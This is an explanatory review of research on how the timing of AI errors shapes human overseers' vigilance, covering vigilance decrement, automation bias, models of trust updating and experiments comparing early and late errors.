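# How the timing of AI errors affects the vigilance of human overseers

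## Supervising a system that is usually right

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person monitors the system and can correct or stop it, as pilots do with autopilots and software developers do with AI programs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight as a main safeguard. The Act also calls for overseers to watch for their own tendency to rely on the system too much. Most systems in wide use are right most of the time, so overseers spend nearly all of the working day looking at correct outputs to find the few that are wrong.

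A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write code and run commands on a computer. Before it runs a command, it shows a prompt that the developer approves or refuses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's own coding agent make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day and approve 97% of the prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. Anthropic nevertheless suspects that users approve out of habit, partly because they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. That comparison is only suggestive, since a developer can reject a safe plan for being the wrong idea. In August 2026 the company began to hand most command decisions to an automated check by default. People still review plans, finished code and high-stakes changes, and most of what they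 review is still fine.

Suppose this developer sees 300 prompts in a week, and three of the commands would do damage. All three might come on Monday morning, or on Friday afternoon after almost 300 harmless ones. Does the order change how carefully the developer reads the next prompt? The answer would help a company decide whether to let people encounter a new system's faults early and whether to insert deliberate errors into a reviewer's queue.

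Current writing on AI agents mostly attributes poor oversight to volume and repetition. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents work faster than people can review them, and warns that this can happen long before any failure gets through. The timing of errors is a separate variable, because two reviewers can handle the same number of prompts at the same speed and still encounter the bad ones at different points.

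### Vigilance and its decline

Vigilance here means a sustained readiness to notice rare errors, and it shows in what a person checks and catches. Psychologists use the word a little more broadly. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli.

Laboratory research on vigilance began when the wartime Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial one step each second and reported when it skipped a step, which happened only 12 times in 20 minutes. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, reports that their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more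 slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* adds that a half-hour break restored performance completely, but telling people to be on high alert at a particular time had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise, separates two quantities. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the typical impressions made by signals and by noise, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the observer reports a signal. Detections fall if sensitivity drops or the criterion becomes stricter, but a stricter criterion also reduces false alarms. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, discuss another possibility,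 that the observer stops attending for stretches at a time. These gaps reduce both detections and false alarms, so in the data they are hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

These failings would look different in the developer with 300 prompts. A developer who had lost sensitivity would read a dangerous command and no longer see what is wrong with it. One with a stricter criterion would notice something odd but approve the command, because odd-looking commands have nearly always been harmless. An inattentive developer would click "approve" without reading.

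In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the vigilance decrement to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to falling sensitivity. More recent work gives less support to the sensitivity explanation. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which only the criterion and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decrement. This matters for the timing of errors because a criterion can depend on experience. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that observers may become stricter as they form a more realistic idea of how rarely signals occur. If so, the AI errors an overseer has already seen help set the criterion, and the order of those errors could affect even an overseer who is rested and alert. The prevalence effect, a tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, is consistent with this explanation.

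### Complacency and automation bias

Unlike Mackworth's observers, people who oversee an automated system have a machine doing the watching for them. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) treats this as a second source of failure, in addition to time on task. People who work with highly reliable systems come to feel unnecessary and put less effort into monitoring.

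The usual name for this is complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions involve a person who monitors an automated system less often than some standard requires and performs worse as a result. Some researchers object to including worse performance in the definition, because complacency is supposed to explain it. It seems better to leave it out and define complacency as checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, whether or not any errors are missed. By this definition, a developer who skims prompts is not necessarily complacent, since skimming may be a sensible use of time if errors are very rare and easy to undo. Researchers use formal models of monitoring to try to estimate how much checking a system's record justifies.

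Operators appear much more prone to complacency when they have other work to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. In a flight-simulation study by Parasuraman and co-workers, described by Gouraud and colleagues, participants detected more than 70% of engine faults when they monitored by hand. Detection dropped substantially when automation took over the monitoring and participants had two other tasks, but not when supervising the automation was their only job. Developers who answer prompts in the middle of a project also have other tasks competing for their attention.

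Automation bias is relying on an automated system instead of weighing the available evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person accepts or acts on a wrong output.

In the report's first experiment, 80 students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events that called for a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments never were, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with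 0.18 among students without the aid. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84, and the errors it caused were concentrated in the few events where it failed.

### Trust, reliance and checking

Skitka also asked the students how accurate the aid's instructions had been. They guessed about 82%, when the true figure was 94%. Although they underestimated the aid's accuracy, they followed most of its wrong instructions.

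The result makes sense if people's opinions of a system can differ from how they act on its output. Trust is a person's stated confidence in a system, which researchers usually measure with a rating. Reliance is how closely the person's decisions follow the system's output. Checking is looking at independent evidence before accepting an output. An invented example shows how much these can differ. An AI system copies payment amounts from 200 scanned invoices and gets four wrong. Two reviewers each go through all 200 amounts and can open the original invoices to compare.

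| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (confidence rating) | 5 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |
| Reliance (amounts accepted) | 197 of 200 | 196 of 200 |
| Checking (invoices opened) | 20 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Errors caught | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Reviewer A is the more sceptical of the two but a much worse safeguard. They rely on the system to almost the same degree, because when nearly everything is correct, a person who checks everything and a person who checks almost nothing will both accept nearly everything. A also rejected two correct amounts. Suppose A hears about a costly mistake and lowers the rating to 3, but keeps opening one invoice in ten. A researcher using a questionnaire would correctly report that errors strongly affect overseers, while a colleague who counted opened invoices would correctly report no effect.

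Even a direct record of someone's actions may not show why they made an error. A person who makes a commission error may not have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have given it too little weight. To distinguish between these explanations, Skitka ran further studies using written scenarios that made the automated advice and the contrary evidence equally prominent. Other researchers track eye movements. Merritt and colleagues cite work in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed the automated process.

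Checking also determines what an overseer can learn. A silent error, such as a wrong payment amount, is one that no alarm, failed test or visible fault reveals. Reviewer A let three of these through and knows of one mistake in 200, while Reviewer B knows of four. Because A's later behaviour depends on the errors A has seen, a run counts as error-free here if A saw no errors in it, though it may contain several. Checking less makes the system look better, which seems to justify checking even less.

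### What the order of errors might do

There are at least three plausible expectations about order, and they conflict.

One possibility is that an early error makes people permanently more careful. Psychologists call the extra weight people give to the first events in a series a primacy effect. An overseer who meets a bad output on the first morning may judge all later outputs in light of it, and has also learned what the system's mistakes look like. Some people seem especially likely to react this way. Merritt and colleagues discuss all-or-none beliefs about machines, which they measure with statements such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken". People who hold such beliefs lose more trust after an error. However, this evidence concerns trust rather than vigilance, and a sharp drop in trust may not last.

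A recency effect, in which people give more weight to the latest events, would produce the opposite result, with late errors weighing more than early ones. Two hundred correct outputs are decent evidence that the cause of an early error was temporary, so an overseer could reasonably give that error less weight over time. An error after a long run of correct outputs is fresh in memory and contradicts what the overseer has come to expect. But the same good record might lead the overseer to dismiss a late error as a fluke, so it is not obvious even in theory that late errors should weigh more.

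Alternatively, a long run without visible errors may itself reduce vigilance, whatever came before it, because it gives people little to do and little reason to expect trouble. Gouraud and colleagues report a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots with nothing to do under high automation drifted into thoughts unrelated to the flight when they could have been planning ahead. If attention declines this way during every quiet period, an error at the start of one does little to keep people vigilant by its end.

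These accounts can be hard to tell apart. If an overseer meets an error at output 5 and then sees 195 correct outputs, a lasting primacy effect would lead to careful checking at output 200, while either forgetting or dulled attention would lead to careless checking. A rest might help distinguish forgetting from dulled attention, since Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour away from the clock, but a rest does not bring back a faded memory of an early error. Even this test would fail if the overseer had stopped checking because they had concluded that errors are rare, since a rest would not change that belief.

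A system's average accuracy does not show when its errors occur, so it cannot by itself predict how closely an overseer will check the system's work. Suppose two systems each make five errors in 500 outputs, so both are 99% accurate. The first makes all its errors in the first 50 outputs, and the second makes all its errors in the last 50. Assuming the overseers notice every error, after 50 outputs the first overseer has seen a system that was right 90% of the time, while the second has seen no errors. After 450 outputs, the first overseer has seen five errors followed by 400 correct outputs, and the second has still seen no errors. If the order of errors affects vigilance, the two overseers will check output 451 differently.

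Averages also hide changes in the overseer's performance. Someone who catches every error in the morning and none in the afternoon may have the same overall catch rate as someone who catches half of them all day. Shalev concludes from Mackworth's work that measuring performance over time reveals such changes.

The order of errors also tends to be mixed up with other factors. An overseer who encounters a late error has been working for longer, and is more tired but also more practised. A cluster of late errors may also mean that the system has become worse, in which case checking more is the right response, not an effect of memory or mood. A fair comparison would therefore give two groups the same number and kind of errors over the same hours of work, vary only when the errors occur, and then record what both groups inspect and catch on an identical set of later outputs.

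## Models of how past errors set the amount of checking

The conflicting expectations about early and late errors come from different ideas of how people learn from a system's record. Researchers have written several of these ideas as equations, which can be used to calculate what an overseer would believe after any sequence of correct and wrong outputs. A complete model must describe both how the overseer estimates the system's error rate from its record and how they use that estimate to decide whether to check the next output.

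### Trust as a running count

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) describes a person's trust with a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. The distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and predicted trust is its mean, *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed and usually larger amount to *b*. The starting values represent what the person believed before seeing any outputs.

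Suppose an overseer starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, which gives a trust of 2/3, or 0.67. A success adds 1 to *a* and a failure adds 3 to *b*. If the first output is wrong, *b* rises to 4 and trust falls to 2/6, or 0.33. If 19 correct outputs come first, *a* rises to 21 and trust to 0.95, and an error on output 20 then lowers trust to 21/25, or 0.84. The late error lowers trust by about a third as much as the early one. But an overseer who sees the error first and then 19 correct outputs also finishes with *a* = 21, *b* = 4 and a trust of 0.84.

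An early error causes a larger drop in trust because the overseer has little other experience to weigh against it. The difference does not last because the model only adds up the overseer's experiences, and their order does not change the total. A researcher who measured trust right after each error would find that early errors matter more, while one who measured the same overseer's trust after output 20 would find no difference.

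This indifference to order is a general feature of ideal Bayesian reasoning. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) explains that a perfect reasoner reaches the same belief whatever order the evidence arrives in, if the pieces of evidence are independent. Weighting failures more heavily keeps trust below the system's real accuracy, but order still doesn't matter. With the weights above, trust in a system that is right 94% of the time would settle at about 0.84. Skitka's students guessed 82% for an aid with that accuracy, although nobody fitted the model to their answers.

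Guo and Yang fitted the model to trust ratings from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat alerts were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical prediction error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Some of that accuracy came from updating the model with a new rating every ten trials. When it was updated only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. The model was less suited to participants whose ratings swung widely throughout, and to four who reported very low trust almost all the time, whatever the drones did.

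For most participants, the fitted weight was larger for failures than for successes. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found what looks like the same asymmetry in a memory test. Each of 75 people completed 40 trials, in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received advice from an automated aid, picked again and rated their trust from 0 to 100. Correct advice raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, depending on whether the person's own answers were right, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

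These averages are weaker evidence than they seem that people weight failures more heavily than successes. An aid that is right 80% of the time produces four successes for every failure, so trust can hold steady only if each loss is about four times as large as each gain. Even with equal weights, failures in the beta model change trust more than successes do whenever trust is above one half. Evidence for unequal weights therefore has to come from fitting a model to the whole series of ratings, as Guo and Yang did.

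Yang and colleagues also found that the loss of trust after an error depended on whether people followed the wrong advice, which a simple count of errors leaves out. Trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led people to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 points when they kept their answer. An error that an overseer catches in time may therefore reduce trust less than one the overseer acts on, even if both come at the same point in the series.

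### Forgetting old outputs

The beta model gives every past output equal weight, however old it is. Suppose instead that a reviewer discounts each past output by a factor of 0.9 for every output that has come since. The latest output then has a weight of 1, the one before it has 0.9, and so on, and the weights of 20 outputs add up to 8.78. If the only error in those 20 outputs came first, its weight is 0.135, and the reviewer's estimated error rate is 0.135/8.78, or about 1.5%. If the error came last, the estimate is 1/8.78, or 11.4%. Without discounting, the estimate is 5% in both cases.

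Discounting older evidence makes sense if the system changes. A developer whose coding agent gets a new version every month has good reason to give less weight to what the old version did. But if the system stays the same, a reviewer who discounts makes too little use of good evidence.

Psychologists often write this kind of learning as a delta rule. After each output, the person moves the old estimate towards what just happened by a fraction called the learning rate. A learning rate of 0.1 gives past outputs the same relative weights as the discount of 0.9.

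Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared rules of this kind with the equal-weight model and several others, using data from 240 students who had classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned whether the advice had been right, then estimated the probability that the next piece of advice would be correct. Each student made 120 or 160 estimates. In seven of the eight groups of students, the adviser's reliability changed without warning.

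A delta rule with two speeds fitted best in seven of the eight groups, and one unusual participant accounted for the exception. Under this rule, a person keeps one estimate that updates slowly and another that updates quickly, and normally reports the slow one. If the two differ by more than some threshold, which suggests that the system may have changed, the person reports the fast one. The equal-weight model did badly, and in two groups it scored worse, after a penalty for complexity, than a model with no learning. One of these was the group whose adviser stayed at 75% throughout, so the students gave extra weight to recent outputs even when there was no change to detect.

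In one group, the fitted learning rates averaged 0.03 and 0.35, with a threshold of 0.31. At the slow rate, an output loses half its weight after about 23 more outputs, and at the fast rate after fewer than two. If a person with these values starts with both estimates at 90%, one error lowers the slow estimate to 87% and the fast one to about 59%. The gap is just under the threshold, so the person reports the slow estimate, 87%. A second error straight afterwards pushes the gap past the threshold, and the person reports the fast estimate, now 38%. A single correct output then brings the gap back under the threshold and the reported estimate back to 85%. On this account, two errors in a row lower the reported estimate far more than two errors a week apart, but the drop may be very brief.

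No single rule described every participant. Among those whose data clearly favoured one model, one of the two delta rules was the best fit for 26% to 61%, depending on the group. A pattern in a group average may therefore poorly predict how a particular overseer will react.

In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people used one simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayesian updating would predict. Such slow learning is compatible with strong reactions to the latest output, since Strickland and colleagues describe people who reacted sharply to single errors but still lagged behind changes in reliability. Participants in the Biswas experiment also carried their estimates from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10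 points higher began the next one 3 to 4 points higher, so an error in one kind of work could affect how a person treats the system in another.

People with higher estimates also accepted the AI's answers more often, which supports the idea that belief drives reliance. These studies recorded beliefs and acceptance but did not record whether people checked the answers.

### When a check is worth making

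To predict checking from an overseer's estimate of the AI's error rate, a model also needs to include the effort of a check and the loss from a missed error. The simplest rule is to check when the estimated error rate multiplied by the loss is greater than the effort. If a check takes 2 minutes and always catches the error, and a missed error wastes 60 minutes, the threshold is an estimated error rate of 2/60, or 3.3%.

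Of the two reviewers who discount old outputs, the one whose error came last now estimates an error rate of 11.4% and checks the next output, while the one whose error came first estimates 1.5% and skips it. If neither discounted, both would estimate 5% and check. The effect of the late error is temporary, because after 11 more correct outputs that reviewer's estimate also falls below 3.3% and the reviewer stops checking. The reviewer whose error came first would have reached that point after 13 correct outputs. With these numbers, an error anywhere in the series leads a reviewer to check about the next dozen outputs.

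Checks sometimes miss errors, and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) makes the chance of detecting one depend on the effort a worker puts into each round of checking. If a 2-minute check catches only half of all errors, the threshold in the example doubles to 6.7%, and even a reviewer who correctly estimates a 5% error rate would do better to stop checking. Poor checking tools can therefore lead a careful person to check less.

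Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long to check as well as whether to check. The time needed to find an error varies at random around an average. A reviewer should not check at all if the error rate is at or below a threshold. Above it, the best checking time is the average finding time multiplied by the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by the threshold. For example, if an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes are lost if it gets through, the threshold is about 0.85%. At ten times that error rate, a reviewer should check for about 11.5 minutes. Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, but it mostly switched between checking everything and checking nothing.

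Rules like these underlie an objection to the idea of complacency. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure does not show that an operator was complacent. An operator who divides attention in the best possible way will look at a very reliable system only occasionally, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how much monitoring was best and then show that the operator did less. On this view, a reviewer who checks less after a long run of correct outputs may have correctly learned that the system is reliable.

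*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts that comparison for a flight simulation by assigning penalties to the way participants divided their attention. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they would have under the model's recommended pattern, but they became more efficient with time, which counts against the idea that they were growing complacent. Unlike the threshold rule, the model's recommended pattern was the same at every level of reliability, so whether people are judged complacent can depend on which model a researcher uses as the standard.

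Moray and Inagaki's argument seems right but incomplete, because the threshold rule uses the overseer's estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 5%, but a reviewer estimates 1.5% and skips a 2-minute check. The reviewer then loses an average of 3 minutes per output to missed errors. Skipping the check makes sense given the reviewer's estimate, but it takes an average of one minute more per output than checking would.

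A short error-free record is also weaker evidence of reliability than people might suppose. By the standard calculation that Lijo uses, 20 checked outputs without an error are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of nearly 14%. A reviewer needs about 90 checked outputs in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 3.3%.

In Lijo's example, underestimating the error rate is also worse than overestimating it. If the true rate is well above the threshold, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per task, counting the damage from missed errors, while one who thinks they are ten times more common loses about 7 minutes. An overseer who is unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards checking.

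### Learned carelessness

The models so far assume that the reviewer finds out whether each output was right. If errors are silent, a reviewer who checks less also finds fewer of them, which can seem to justify checking even less, as with Reviewer A's invoices. Psychologists call this loop learned carelessness.

Suppose a system makes silent errors in 5% of its outputs. A reviewer checks the first 100 and finds five errors, then gets busy and checks only half of the next 100. These also contain five errors, but the reviewer will probably find only two or three. If the reviewer treats every unchecked output as correct, the estimated error rate falls to about 2.5%. That is below the 3.3% threshold, so the reviewer stops checking, and the next 100 outputs appear to contain no errors.

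This decline begins when the reviewer mistakenly divides the errors found by all 100 outputs instead of the 50 checked. Dividing by 50 would still give an estimate of about 5%. Once checking has stopped, however, dividing correctly can't fix the estimate, because no new evidence comes in. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate keeps checking and gradually corrects the estimate after seeing correct outputs, while one who underestimates it stops checking and may never discover the mistake.

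One early error can then have lasting effects even on an overseer with a short memory, which forgetting alone would not predict. An overseer who sees no errors early on and stops checking after output 15 will miss a silent error at output 20, even though a recency effect should give such a late error great weight. Another overseer who catches an error at output 10 may still be checking at output 20, catch that error too, and go on checking. If the error at output 20 instead crashes a program, both overseers notice it and the difference between them may disappear.

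Lüdtke and Möbus (2005), in *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness*, modelled learned carelessness in a simulated pilot. They started with the correct procedure for operating an aircraft's autopilot and had the simulation degrade it as learned carelessness would. They then used formal verification, an exhaustive mathematical search, to find which errors the degraded procedure could cause. Their case study covered the autopilot of a small aircraft, the Piper Cheyenne, at Lufthansa's flight training centre. They wanted to find design problems before an aircraft entered service, so the study shows more about how to use the idea in engineering than about how fast real pilots become careless. Manzey and colleagues describe a related pair of feedback loops, in which successes build trust and failures reduce it.

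*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that telling overseers the true error rate at the start would keep them checking for long. In its model, people average the stated rate with what they see, giving it the same weight as a certain number of observed outputs. If a warning of 10% errors counts as 20 outputs, then after 40 correct outputs the estimate is 2 in 60, right at the 3.3% threshold for checking. After one more correct output, the warning no longer justifies a check. Silent errors would make this worse, since a reviewer who misses them may count them as correct outputs.

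Trattner distinguishes tasks that a person can complete by copying the AI's answer from tasks that require examining the evidence. In the model, perceived reliability affects checking only in the first kind. If this is right, the order of errors should matter most where a person can accept an output with a single click, and very little where they must enter a figure from the original document to complete a form. Trattner has so far tested the model only in simulations.

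### How rare errors shift the criterion

According to signal detection theory, an overseer who looks at every output will still miss more errors if their criterion for reporting one becomes stricter. The best criterion depends on how common errors are.

According to the theory, an observer should report an error when the evidence favours "error" over "no error" by at least the ratio

*β* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss),

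where *p* is the error rate. When errors are rare, *p* is small and *β* is large, so the observer should demand stronger evidence. If impressions of correct and wrong outputs vary equally, the criterion belongs at *d′*/2 + (ln *β*)/*d′*, measured from the typical impression of a correct output.

Suppose that the two reviewers who discount old outputs both have a sensitivity, *d′*, of 2, and that a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer whose error came last believes that *p* is 11.4%, sets the criterion at 0.33, and would catch 95% of errors while querying 37% of correct outputs. The one whose error came first believes that *p* is 1.5%, sets the criterion at 1.38, and would catch 73% of errors while querying 8% of correct outputs. On the same outputs, this reviewer would miss more than five times as many errors as the other, despite having the same sensitivity.

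Real observers may not put the criterion exactly where the formula does, but for the order of errors, the direction of the shift matters more than the exact position. That direction depends on how the observer remembers the record. A researcher who counted only how many outputs a reviewer opened would also miss a stricter criterion.

### What each model predicts

None of the fitted models produces a lasting primacy effect on its own. In the beta model, an early error has a larger effect that later disappears, and in the delta rules its effect gradually fades. Learned carelessness can produce a lasting effect if errors are silent. Biswas and colleagues describe another mechanism, confirmation bias, in which people give more weight to evidence that agrees with what they already believe. An overseer who distrusted the system after an early error would then learn less from each later success.

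The models predict different results for the fair comparison described earlier, in which one group encounters its errors early and the other late, and both then review the same new outputs.

| Model | Predicted effect of order | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight beta model | Early errors cause a larger drop in trust at first, but both groups end up checking equally | The groups still differ on the new set |
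| Discounted record | The late-error group checks more for a while | The difference does not shrink as correct outputs accumulate |
| Two-speed delta rule | Errors close together cause a sharper but brief rise in checking | Clustered and scattered errors have the same effect |
| Confirmation bias | The early-error group goes on checking more | A run of correct outputs quickly removes the difference |
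| Learned carelessness | Early errors prolong checking, and late silent errors have no effect on people who have stopped | Checking declines just as fast when someone reports every error to the overseer |
| Shifted criterion | The early-error group inspects as much but queries fewer doubtful outputs | Catches fall without a fall in false alarms |

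## Experiments on trust and advice-taking after early and late errors

The models differ on whether an early or a late error should matter more. Researchers can test this by changing where an error falls in a series while keeping the system's overall accuracy the same. Some of these experiments measure how much people say they trust the system, and others measure how far they follow its advice. The two measures tend to give conflicting results. People who have just seen a late error usually report less trust than people who saw one early on, but early errors seem to reduce advice-taking more.

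### Algorithm aversion

Much of the research on how people react to a machine's mistakes concerns algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it predicts better than people do. The best-known evidence comes from five studies that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* describes these studies, in which participants predicted real outcomes, such as the success of MBA students or the number of airline passengers leaving different US states. Before choosing whose forecasts to rely on, some participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, some watched a person, and others watched both or neither. Participants who had seen the algorithm's mistakes were much less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than the human.

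People do not always react this way. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) also discusses algorithm appreciation, a preference for algorithms that people consider competent or objective. In the paper's own experiment, one group spent most of the session studying the records of human forecasters. When they could choose between a human and an AI for the final round, at least three quarters chose the AI.

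Dietvorst and his colleagues compared people who had seen an algorithm's errors with people who had not, so their studies cannot show whether the timing of the errors matters. Participants also chose a forecaster only once, so the studies cannot show whether they would have gone back to the algorithm after a few good predictions.

### Trust ratings at the end of a session

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested timing directly by showing 364 people 14 images each, with labels supposedly given by an AI classifier. Some participants played a military operator looking for security risks, and the rest a social media moderator protecting children from harmful images. The classifier either made no mistakes or mislabeled one image, which was the first, the last or a random one in between. Every mistake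 was a false alarm, and a separate group of 117 people had already judged which false alarms were severe. After the last image, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

Average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last, a very small difference on a five-point scale. Timing looked highly significant in the main analysis, but that analysis included people who had seen no mistakes, and they reported the most trust. When Freel and colleagues left them out, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047, meaning that differences this large would arise about 5% of the time if timing had no effect). This test covered any difference in trust between first, last and random mistakes, so it does not establish that a last mistake lowers trust more than a first one.

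Severity made more difference. Trust averaged 2.72 when a severe mistake came last, the lowest of any combination, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. Because 3.35 is slightly above the average for all the minor-mistake groups, a minor mistake in the last image did not visibly reduce trust. The significant differences between individual groups were all in the military task, where trust after a severe last mistake was 0.85 points lower than with no mistake and 0.91 points lower than after a minor last mistake. No significant difference is listed between a severe first mistake and a severe last mistake in the same task, which is the most useful comparison for judging timing.

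The participants' comments suggest how an early mistake loses its effect. One moderator thought the classifier was bad when it got the first image wrong, but decided it was "surprisingly really good" after it got the others right. People in the military task were less forgiving. One wrote that the later successes meant nothing because the classifier had shown it could make substantial mistakes, and that a human should always check it. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could raise trust, deliberately or not, by arranging outputs so that the last ones are correct.

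A run of consecutive errors may lower trust more than the same number scattered through a session. In a 2023 experiment, Wang, Lu and colleagues had people work with an automatic system that solved CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to block bots. The system made a run of errors early, midway or late in the task, or made no such run. Runs lowered trust even when average reliability was the same. Trust was significantly lower with a late run than with no run, which the researchers attribute to the peak-end rule, the idea that people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. However, this comparison does not show that a late run is worse than an early one. The effect of runs also fits the two-speed delta rule, under which errors close together suggest that the system has changed.

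Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, found a clearer recency effect. Younger and older adults drove a simulated agricultural vehicle with an imperfect collision-warning system while performing a manual tracking task. The system made its errors in the first half of the session, in the second half, or throughout. The more recent the errors were, the less people trusted the system and the less reliable they thought it had been. Sanchez also measured reliance by counting how often drivers pressed the space bar instead of depending on the system. These patterns differed according to whether the system tended to give false alarms or to miss obstacles. Older adults also adjusted to the system's behaviour, but more slowly.

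### Trust reported along the way

Some experiments with robots have asked for trust ratings during the task, because a single rating at the end cannot show how trust changed during the session. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) gave people difficult robot-driving tasks in which the robot's autonomous mode became unreliable at different points. The drops in reliability affected both people's trust and when and how often they switched the autonomous mode on or off. Trust depended more on the participants' own actions than on the robot's performance. This is a little like Yang and colleagues' finding that wrong advice reduces trust more when a person follows it.

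Desai and others, including the roboticist Holly Yanco, measured trust in real time in a 2013 follow-up. In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco describes an experiment with 12 operators and another with 16. The operators had to follow the correct path without hitting anything, perform secondary tasks and report their trust as they went. An early drop in reliability harmed real-time trust differently from a drop in the middle or near the end. Yanco argues that surveys taken after a run can hide such differences because people give extra weight to the beginning or the end in hindsight. With so few operators, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

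The larger group also received feedback from the robot. Feedback did not change the operators' trust, but those who received it divided control between themselves and the robot more effectively, switched modes more often and had a higher workload.

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that first impressions can last. Participants reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label and a highlighted region meant to explain it. Nineteen of the labels were correct. One group saw all the correct labels first, and the other saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

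Among people with training in entomology, those who saw correct labels first reported much more trust on average. This is weaker evidence of a bias towards first impressions than it seems, because average trust would also differ greatly between the two orders if each person's trust simply equalled the share of labels that had been correct so far. At the eight points when participants gave ratings, that share averages 80% if the correct labels come first and 17% if the wrong ones do, although it ends at 47.5% in both cases.

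Other results from the experiment are harder to explain this way. If trust followed the running share of correct labels, it should have risen a great deal in the group that saw the wrong labels first. Among the trained participants in that group, it rose only slightly and stayed low, and just 8 of the 27 described any increase when asked afterwards. One noticed that the system had become much more accurate, but by then distrusted it because its early misidentifications were "too scandalous". At the end, trained participants who had seen the correct labels first also gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy than those who had seen the errors first. Both groups had seen the same 40 labels, and those who saw the correct labels first had just seen 21 errors in a row. The equal-weight beta model does not predict this primacy effect.

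Order had no significant effect on the novices, who trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues suggest that the novices could not tell which labels were wrong. If so, they would not have noticed errors to react to, whether early or late. The system also performed badly. An overseer who sees 21 errors before the first correct output has very good reason to distrust the system, and might react quite differently to one early error from a system that is right 99% of the time.

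### Whether people follow the advice

*When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two experiments that measured how people used an algorithm's predictions. The algorithm made a substantial error either when people had just started using it or after they had used it for an extended period. An early error caused a substantial and lasting drop in reliance, while a late error caused a smaller, temporary one. But when people had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect.

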